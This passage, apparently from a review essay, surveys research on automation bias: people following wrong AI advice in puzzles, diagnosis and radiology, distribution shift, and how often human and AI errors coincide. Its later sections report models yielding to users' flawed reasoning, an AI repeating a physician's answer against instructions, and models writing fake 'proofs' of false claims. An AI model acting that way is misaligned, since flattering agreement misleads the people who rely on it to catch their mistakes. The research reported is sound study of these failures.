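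People also differed in how easily a wrong answer swayed them. In the first puzzle experiment, trust in AI that was one standard deviation higher was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, was associated with about a quarter of the odds. These are correlations, and people who do well on such tests may see the right answer for themselves rather than be more sceptical of AI.

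### Doctors who received flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations.

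Doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if it did no harm on the others, the loss on the cases with errors could have been about 28 points.

The trial shows that even doctors with this training do worse with flawed AI advice than with sound advice. It can't show whether the AI did more harm than good, because no group worked without it. If doctors would have scored 80% alone, the flawed advice, which had errors in half the cases, lowered their scores, but if they would have scored 65%, it raised them. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it.

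Some other studies also measured how people performed without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked unaided. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than no advice, although the study doesn't show how often a real system would give wrong advice.

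### How much experience protects people

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. They saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
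|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners but still followed many of them. The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference between the two came from the right advice helping.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* avoids that problem because its nine readers examined the same brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on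 only 30 readings.

Trainees showed the same pattern when the AI was too reassuring or too alarming. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology trainees on cancer cases, while trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation did about as well as before. Experience probably helps because the doctor recognises the case and can see that the AI is wrong. If so, it should help less on unfamiliar inputs, where a specialist may perform more like a beginner.

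### Remedies that reduce over-reliance

One possible remedy is to show people another opinion beside the AI's. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three online experiments where people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgement of every review. These participants followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the extra opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

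Over-reliance fell by more than under-reliance rose, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Each extra percentage point of under-reliance therefore cancelled out a three-point drop in over-reliance. General scepticism becomes a worse remedy as AI improves. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, each extra point would cancel out a 19-point drop.

The third experiment had 336 participants, some of whom could request another opinion. Those who did so at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the extra opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may have been more careful to begin with, although the researchers compared them with similar participants who saw no extra opinions.

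Changing how the AI presents its advice can lead to the same trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overruled an AI 39% of the time when it was wrong and 28% of the time when it was right. With one interface, people followed 77% of the right advice, compared with 68% with another, but they overruled only 35% of the wrong advice, compared with 44%. The interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but didn't make them better at choosing when to follow it.

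A signal that varies from case to case could work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also received a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour beside each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

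The trial can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. The planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. Because the researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, other models could recognise the errors without being better than ChatGPT. On an input unfamiliar to all the models, they might make the same mistake, and the light would then be green.

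### Warnings about an answer already given

The puzzle experiments aren't directly comparable to an AI check. A check would probably have raised no warning where the assistant gave a wrong answer that the person would have reached anyway. Only wrong answers on puzzles that people would have solved alone resemble false alarms. In the second puzzle experiment, frequent users without a time limit solved 20% of puzzles when the assistant was wrong, while people in the same condition solved 47% without it. This rough comparison suggests that wrong answers made frequent users miss more than half of the puzzles they would have solved alone.

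Committing to an answer first may offer some protection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. An AI then gave its view on five of them, and the students could change their answers. In one experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI gave the wrong answer to it. After a conversation with the AI, 42% of students gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% when the AI stated its answer without reasons.

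The AI's earlier record mattered too, but only for students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier question:

| Correct answers given up on the fifth question | Students had learned the earlier answers | Students had not |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, AI right on the first four | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, AI wrong on the first four | 21% | 48% |
| Bare verdict, AI right on the first four | 25% | 19% |
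| Bare verdict, AI wrong on the first four | 6% | 16% |

Two thirds of the students who had seen the AI be right four times then gave up a correct answer on its advice. This complicates the view that reliance should match accuracy. Feedback rightly taught the students to trust a good adviser, but that trust made the adviser's first mistake more convincing. Students without feedback didn't learn to distrust an AI that had been wrong every time; the difference between 48% and 38% could be chance.

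Students were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the AI persuaded them on about 89% of the questions they had answered least confidently, and false arguments worked as well as true ones. On the first question they discussed, which they had usually answered with high confidence, true arguments against their answer succeeded 88% of the time and false ones 54%. People seem able to tell a good argument from a bad one when they know something about the subject, so they are probably least able to overrule a wrong warning on unfamiliar inputs.

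These rates may be higher than they would be in a real check, because the researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and let it use false information. The students also had little to lose by changing their minds. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial, who were treating patients, fully followed only about a fifth of red alerts.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 medical students to rank the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using an ordinary chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced did not indicate whether the AI had helped. No comparison group ranked the diagnoses twice without AI, and some students might have changed their rankings anyway.

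Whether corrections outnumber new mistakes also depends on how many false alarms the AI raises. Suppose a clinician makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong, and acts on 70% of correct warnings, as in the earlier example. The AI misses 10% of her errors on inputs familiar to it and 60% on unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5% of her correct diagnoses on familiar inputs and 10% on unfamiliar ones. If she gives up correct answers as often as the students did, the results are as follows:

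| Inputs | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses given up after a conversation (42% of false alarms) | Right diagnoses given up after a bare verdict (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the AI | 63 | 19 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar to the AI | 28 | 38 | 15 |

On unfamiliar inputs, a check that gives reasons for its verdict would add about ten errors, even though the clinician searched as carefully as she would have alone. A check that gives only a verdict would remove about 13. The example assumes that she acts on correct warnings equally often either way, but she might ignore more of them if the AI gave no reasons.

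## Whether people notice that an input is unfamiliar to the AI

A clinician who knew that a case was unlike the AI's training data could disregard the lack of a warning and search for errors as carefully as she would without the AI. Few experiments have tested whether people notice such cases, and their results conflict. In one, people agreed less with an AI's wrong answers when the inputs were unfamiliar, though this is weaker evidence that they noticed the unfamiliarity than it seems. In another, people relied on the AI more on unfamiliar inputs.

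### When the AI leaves its training range

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data an AI learned from and the inputs it later receives. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a program for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. If a hospital sends ambulance patients to one scanner, and these patients have more broken hips, a program could score well partly by recognising the scanner. When the hospital replaces that scanner, the program loses the clue and gets worse, although the bones look the same as ever to a radiologist.

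An image that is unfamiliar to the AI may look ordinary to a radiologist, and *Failing Loudly* (2019) notes that machine learning systems tend to fail silently on unexpected inputs. Average accuracy can also hide the problem. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the model with the best average can, in a new setting, be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data.

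Unfamiliar inputs don't always make an AI less accurate, however. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested ways of combining human and AI forecasts on topics left out of the training data. Accuracy fell little or not at all on some topics, and it rose on one set of questions about prices. Someone who distrusted an AI on every unfamiliar input would therefore sometimes reject good advice.

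### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately created distribution shift in three datasets. The first covered 40,551 criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would break the terms of release before trial by missing court or being rearrested. The second covered 7,214 defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The third contained online biographies, and the task was to guess which of five professions each person had.

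The researchers trained a simple model for each task, using only defendants aged at least 25 (26 for the reoffending task) or biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore unfamiliar to the AI. The researchers chose these cutoffs to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible.

In each task, about 1,300 online participants each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. A sixth never saw the AI's predictions, a third saw them only during training, and half saw a prediction beside every case. The display showed which features had influenced the prediction but did not mark unfamiliar cases.

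| Share of correct answers | People alone, familiar to the AI | People alone, unfamiliar to the AI | AI alone, familiar | AI alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

Guessing would have been right half the time in the two tasks about defendants, so the AI did only slightly better than chance on young defendants.

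In the release and reoffending tasks, people agreed with the AI roughly ten percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. They also agreed less with its wrong predictions. This held in all six groups for release and three of the six for reoffending. Liu, Lai and Tan suggest that people seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong outside its training range.

Results from the group that never saw a prediction cast doubt on this. In the release task, its members also matched the AI's wrong answers less often on young defendants, and they can't have noticed anything about an AI whose output they never saw. They judged young defendants differently from a model that had learned only from older ones. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups with lower agreement saw no predictions while judging. In the release task, every group that had seen predictions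 at any stage also agreed less with the AI's *correct* answers on young defendants, which spotting its mistakes would not explain.

A more direct test compares people who saw the AI's wrong prediction with people who judged the same kind of case without it. On unfamiliar inputs in all three tasks, those who saw the prediction were generally more likely to give the same wrong answer. If they noticed that the AI was outside its training range, that was not enough to make them ignore its prediction. Some participants could change a defendant's age or criminal record on screen and watch the prediction change, but this did not make them less likely to agree with wrong predictions.

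#### The reversal in the profession task

People agreed with the AI slightly more often on short biographies, which were unfamiliar to it, than on long ones. The difference was under four percentage points, was statistically significant in only one group, and came mostly from cases where the AI's prediction was correct. People who could see the AI's answer agreed with its wrong predictions about equally often for short and long biographies.

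Liu, Lai and Tan suggest that short texts left people unsure of themselves, so they overruled the AI less often. But people working alone got 68.4% of the short biographies right, compared with 63.5% of the long ones. The short biographies may have been easier, in which case people would have matched the AI's correct answers more often even without relying on it.

The experiment does show that people retain some ability to judge inputs that are unfamiliar to the AI. People with AI help did worse than the AI alone on familiar inputs in every task, but the gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar ones. In the tasks about defendants, the gap disappeared, mainly because the AI got worse. People with AI help did not do significantly better than the AI alone in any group.

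### Relying more when the AI does worse

By contrast, *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found that people relied on the AI more when inputs were unfamiliar to it, even though it performed worse on them, according to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022).

One possible reason is that inputs unfamiliar to an AI are often hard for people too, and people rely more on algorithms when they struggle. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found the latter in three online experiments. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the defendant tasks also did worse on young defendants, yet agreed with the AI less about them.

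People may also assume that an AI is competent until they learn otherwise. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell which statements were lies. When they received advice from a poor AI without knowing its quality, they detected fewer lies than they could have on their own, partly because of their expectations of AI. Telling them how good the AI was restored their performance. When a usually good AI receives an input outside its training range, people are likewise getting poor advice without being told its quality.

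*Human Learning about AI* (2024) cites a well-known 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which highly trained management consultants had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the AI. Models have improved so much since then that the study provides little evidence about which tasks AI can do now. But people can still make the same mistake, because they have to keep relearning the limits of a tool that changes several times a year.

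### Making the same adjustment for every case

Even people who suspect that an AI is weaker on unusual cases may not correct for it enough. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested this by having people adjust an AI's numerical predictions, both for inputs that resembled its training data and for outliers that did not. They expected "naive adjustment", in which people make similar corrections to both kinds of prediction even though the outliers need larger ones.

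Suppose an AI predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. It underestimates by 2 days for ordinary patients and by 10 days for patients older than any in its training data. A nurse who sees only one kind of patient could learn the right correction fairly easily. If she sees equal numbers of both, she might add 4 days for ordinary patients and 6 for unusual ones, which is a step in the right direction but too small:

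| | Ordinary patients | Unusual patients | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction, unadjusted | 2 days too low | 10 days too low | 6 days |
| Nurse adds 4 and 6 days | 2 days too high | 4 days too low | 3 days |
| Nurse adds 3 and 8 days after a warning about unusual patients | 1 day too high | 2 days too low | 1.5 days |

The nurse's predictions are better than the AI's overall, but no better for ordinary patients. The problem would be worse if unusual patients were rare. If they made up one patient in twenty and she added the average correction of 2.4 days to every prediction, her predictions would be off by 0.4 days for ordinary patients and 7.6 days for unusual ones.

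In the experiment, people who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual inputs deviated from the best possible prediction by 143% to 176% more, on average, than people who saw only one kind. People who saw only unusual inputs did much better than those who saw the mixture, so the main difficulty was telling the two kinds apart and responding differently to each.

In a second experiment, warning people that an input was an outlier reduced the deviation by 35% on average. Telling them that an input resembled the training data reduced it by 28%, and using both labels reduced it by 49%. If these reductions applied to the deviations in the first experiment, people who saw both labels would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of input. The labels also worked in a third experiment in which some inputs lay just outside the training range, where an outlier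 is harder to define.

The labels worked by distinguishing one case from another. General warnings can also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments with a medical setting that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. But a general warning gives people no reason to treat an unusual case differently from an ordinary one, so it could leave naive adjustment unchanged.

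A clinician would make the same mistake if she became equally confident every time an AI check raised no warning. She would be a little too cautious about ordinary cases and far too confident about unusual ones.

### Learning where an AI fails from its mistakes

DiSorbo and colleagues could define an outlier because they knew the range of the training data. Users of a large language model usually don't know what it was trained on, so they have to infer its limits from its mistakes. Those limits can be surprising, since a model may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard.

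Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to an AI tool's errors. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each one it drew correctly.

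People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It made little difference whether they had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and that gap could be due to chance. The researchers had expected easy failures to lower bids more, because earlier studies had found that people judge an AI as less accurate after such mistakes.

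If the tool's success rate had carried over to the new diagrams, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five errors in ten. Bids fell by only 5 or 6 cents, although the value fell by 20. Participants may have had other reasons to bid low, since they had to write the descriptions themselves and might have doubted their own skill. Still, they responded weakly to a large difference in accuracy that the researchers had summarised for them.

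Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an AI with strange weaknesses if the pattern is clear, as they do with calculators. The pattern in this experiment was clear because the diagrams appeared in rough order of difficulty. But we can't tell from the average bid whether people learned it. Someone who had learned it would bid high for diagrams the tool could draw and low for the others, and could have the same average as someone who had learned nothing.

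An experiment by Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, suggests that people let an AI's errors on one task affect how much they rely on it for another. The 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops would need, and could hand either prediction to an AI. They had a simple rule for one crop but had to work out the other for themselves. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people also handed over fewer predictions for the easier one, even though the AI's predictions for that crop were as good as possible. Errors on the easier crop could instead make people hand over more predictions for the harder one.

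A clinician who behaved like this might see an AI fail on a rare disease and start ignoring its valid warnings about common ones. She would rely on the AI less overall but be no better at recognising inputs that are unfamiliar to it.

### Rare cases and new ones

Whether an input is rare is a different question from whether it is unfamiliar to the AI. An AI's training data may cover a rare inherited disease well, while a new X-ray scanner can make every image in a hospital unfamiliar to the AI even when none of the patients are unusual.

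People searching for fraud, defects or medical abnormalities miss a larger share of them when they are rare, even if they know what to look for. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) describe this as the prevalence effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. People also label much of the data that AI learns from, so if they overlook rare abnormalities, the AI may learn to overlook them too.

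An AI check could add to the prevalence effect by making the remaining errors rarer. Suppose 10% of a clinician's diagnoses are wrong, and an AI checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Only about one in 90 of the unflagged diagnoses is then wrong, compared with one in 10 before the check. When she reviews the unflagged diagnoses, she may miss a larger share of the errors, even if she spends as long on each diagnosis.

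In an experiment by Alberdi's team, mammogram readers missed most of the cancers that the software had not marked. They had seldom met such cancers in their earlier work with the software. The experiment did not vary how common these cancers were, so it can't show how much their rarity contributed to the misses.

When targets are rare, organisations can add extra examples so that people see them more often. This helps much less with novel problems, because organisations can't prepare examples of problems they haven't foreseen.

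### What helps people notice

Some people relied less on an AI when inputs were outside its training range, and others relied more. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish why, but three conditions probably matter.

People need some knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answer. In interviews before their main experiment, Liu, Lai and Tan found that people disagreed with the AI when its reasons contradicted their intuitions. One participant thought a drug offence was minor, so he rejected the AI's prediction that the defendant would break the release terms. But intuition can mislead. The AI had also learned that violent offences were associated with *keeping* to the terms, which people found hard to believe, though it may well have been true.

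In the crop experiment, people had a rule for the easier crop but not for the harder one. When the AI made systematic errors on the easier crop, people who were more accurate than the AI delegated fewer predictions to it. On the harder crop, people delegated less whether or not they were more accurate than the AI. This suggests that a clinician can judge the AI better on inputs familiar to her than on inputs unfamiliar to both her and the AI.

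It also helps if people can see that an input is unfamiliar to the AI. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) gave people a score for how closely each input resembled the AI's training data. The score helped them decide when to trust the AI, and they partly learned to tell which inputs would score highly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices overlapped with the high-scoring inputs by 0.75 for images, 0.66 for audio and 0.64 for motion data. People may therefore find it harder to learn what is unfamiliar to an AI when they can't easily interpret the data themselves.

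It can also help to tell people which groups of inputs an AI handles well or badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 people, on tasks involving fake reviews, satellite images and birds. The descriptions could help people identify the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

People can also identify some of these weak spots in advance. Lai and colleagues asked 240 people to choose keywords that mark comments where an AI could be trusted to detect abuse. Their choices made the AI more precise, but when it was trained on a different online community, it still did no better than simple keyword rules without AI.

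People may not correct an AI's mistake even when they can see that the input is unfamiliar to it. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), 130 people supervised an AI that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each screen showed 15 pictures, including five mistakes, and a yellow border marked each mistake as a low-confidence answer. Half of the participants saw mistakes on cats and dogs, while the rest saw mistakes on other animals, such as squirrels, that they knew the AI had never learned to recognise.

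The people who saw squirrels understood better how the AI worked, but they corrected slightly fewer mistakes, 4.25 out of five compared with 4.57. They also responded faster, and may have paid less attention because the AI's failures seemed predictable. Harris and colleagues caution that the difference is small and could be a fluke. Participants also had only 18 seconds per screen, so some may have run out of time.

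Finally, people need feedback on how the AI performs on unfamiliar inputs. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people without feedback may judge an AI by whether it agrees with answers they are sure of. Those answers usually concern ordinary cases, so they are little help in judging how the AI does on unusual ones. Published accuracy figures have the same weakness. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that figures from one dataset become unreliable when the AI does worse on inputs outside its training range.

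People notice when an AI's advice keeps getting worse. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, reports an experiment in which the quality of an AI's advice on images declined for a while. Participants trusted it less and less, and their trust did not fully return when the advice improved. A hospital might see a similar run of errors if its new scanner produces images that are unfamiliar to the AI. With a single odd case, the clinician has no run of errors to learn from and has to notice that the case is odd before any feedback arrives.

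When unfamiliar inputs are rare, people are slow to learn that the AI is less reliable on them, even if they are told of every error. In the earlier example, 95% of inputs were familiar to the AI, with a 2% error rate, and 5% were unfamiliar, with a 30% error rate. Over 100 inputs, a person would see about two errors on familiar inputs and one or two on unfamiliar ones. To recognise the difference in reliability, she would have to notice that the errors on unfamiliar inputs came from only five cases. There is also a 17% chance that the AI would make no errors on those five, which would make unfamiliar inputs seem safer than familiar ones.

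An automatic warning could spare her from learning this way. It is fairly easy to build when the inputs are a few numbers, since software can check, for example, whether a patient's age lies outside the training range. A free-text clinical note has no such range, and two notes that look alike to a clinician may differ in ways that matter to the AI.

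## Whether the AI's mistakes are independent of the person's

An accurate AI can still be a poor checker if its few mistakes are on the same cases as the person's. If a clinician and an AI each misdiagnose 10 patients in every 100, the AI could catch all 10 of the clinician's errors or none, depending on how many of the same patients they both misdiagnose. The AI's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to determine *c*, the chance that it misses an error the person has missed.

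### Counting the errors that both make

To estimate *c*, researchers can give the same cases to people and to an AI separately. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did this with 3,957 questions, such as whether a claim was true or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer among three online raters as the human answer and compared it with the answer of Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The figures in brackets show what the shares would have been if the two sets of errors were independent:

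| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% (40.8%) | 12.7% (21.7%) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (24.5%) | 22.0% (13.0%) |

The AI was wrong on 35% of all questions, but on 59% of the questions that people got wrong. If it had checked these people's answers, it would have missed far more errors than you would expect from its overall accuracy. The exact figures probably don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks on which both people and models often fail.

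Errors don't always coincide this much. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared specially trained models with a panel of experts on 89 pitches for management research. Its counts imply that the models were wrong on 37% of all the pitches and 38% of those that most experts got wrong. This is very close to what we would expect if the models' errors were independent of the experts'.

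People and AI make some of the same mistakes partly because some cases are hard for both. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. They also cite evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are difficult for AI too. Language models may also learn clinicians' habits of thought from medical texts. Other causes of error are not shared. Clinicians get tired, for example, and a model's diagnosis can change when the same notes are put in a different order.

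A person and an AI still tend to make a better pair than two AIs. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025, cited by Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser) compared physicians' and models' diagnoses of the same 2,133 written cases. Physicians' errors differed from models' more than models' errors differed from each other.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Adding a second AI to a check may therefore help less than the second AI's accuracy suggests.

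A clinic would struggle to measure *c* for itself. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose an audit in which clinicians and an AI diagnose the same cases separately, and the AI fails the audit if both are wrong more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. In their example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7 cases per 1,000. With so few joint errors, even an AI whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000. Inputs unfamiliar to the AI would make up a small part of any sample.

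### When the AI has seen the person's answer

In these comparisons, the person and the AI worked separately, but an AI checking someone's work usually sees their answer, which can lead it to make the same mistake. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour each to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group saw the AI's assessment before answering. The other group answered first, then gave the AI both the case and their answer.

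Physicians scored 85% when they used the AI first, 82% when they used it second, and 75% with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance. The physicians who used the AI second scored the 75% before they used it, so part of their later gain may have come from looking at the case again. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI's second opinion raised scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

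The researchers then compared the AI's diagnoses with the physicians' in a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of 29 cases (3%) when the AI had answered first, and in 14 of 29 (48%) when it had seen the physician's answer. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The AI sometimes followed the physician's answer even when instructed to disregard it.

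Repeating a physician's diagnoses doesn't necessarily make the AI miss the right one. The AI listed five diagnoses and the physicians three, so it had room to add the correct answer. To see whether it would, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model worked alone and then with a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. The flawed reasoning made the models list the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely:

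| Model | Fall in the share of cases with the correct diagnosis listed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 points |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 10.4 points |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 1.7 to 4.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6 to 4.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about none |

GPT-5 without extended reasoning missed the diagnosis in 24.5% of cases alone and in 34.9% after reading the flawed reasoning. If *c* rose by that much for the hypothetical clinician who searches less carefully because of the check, the errors left over would rise from 16.5% to 19%. With no check, she would have left 20%. The AI's tendency to follow her reasoning would therefore cancel most of the check's benefit.

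All these models are older than today's best, and the physicians' trial ran in the winter of 2024–25. Newer models still differ a great deal in how much a user's opinion sways them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 11 models for moral judgements on short scenarios and then had a user state the opposite view. The user's comment did not shift Claude Opus 5's verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than it did without the comment. Across ten of the models, the effect was about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's own answers had varied between attempts than on those where its answers had always agreed.

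The scenarios had no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured whether models yielded, not whether they were wrong. If models behave similarly with diagnoses, they will yield most on cases they find uncertain, which probably include many unfamiliar ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model adopts a wrong answer more readily when it already finds that answer plausible. When checking a person's work, the AI would then be most likely to miss the mistakes it was already inclined to make.

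A model that rarely changes its answer has drawbacks too. When Lopez's team argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o switched from its correct diagnosis 97% of the time, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so only 6–7% of the time. But GPT-5 also accepted only about 27% of valid corrections. This does limited harm when the AI is checking a clinician's reasoning, because the clinician makes the final decision and can dismiss a mistaken warning.

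### False claims from new mathematics

Mathematics offers a clearer test of whether an AI will accept a user's mistake, because researchers can ask it to prove a false statement. *BrokenMath* (2025) did this with altered competition problems. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that the best model in that test gave "proofs" of false statements about 29% of the time.

Current models do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a test that draws false claims from new research papers every month. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August claims contained a supposed proof. The model identified the claim as false in 77 responses and reported in the other 91 that it could not prove the claim. A mathematician who had relied on such a claim would have received a clear warning less than half the time, although an admission of failure might also prompt her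 to recheck it.

Not every leading model is this cautious. A response earns full marks for identifying the claim as false and two thirds for admitting that it has no proof, so a model that always gave the second response would have scored 66.7%. On the October claims, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%.

Models scored about the same on material from before and after their release, which suggests that recent publication alone does not make a problem harder for them. The source of the errors may matter more. In earlier editions of the test, researchers created the false claims by altering true statements, and GPT-6 Astra scores close to the maximum on the first edition. Since August, the false claims have been conjectures and predictions that mathematicians made before a new paper refuted them. People actually made these mistakes, so they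 are closer to what *c* measures. The newer claims may just be harder, but the contrast is a reason for caution about estimates of *c* from seeded errors.

### Errors in written proofs and papers

Rejecting a false claim is easier than finding the faulty step in an argument for a true one. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 solutions for models to grade. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between two human experts was 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Most AI checks are done without these, and under that condition the best model scored 0.53.

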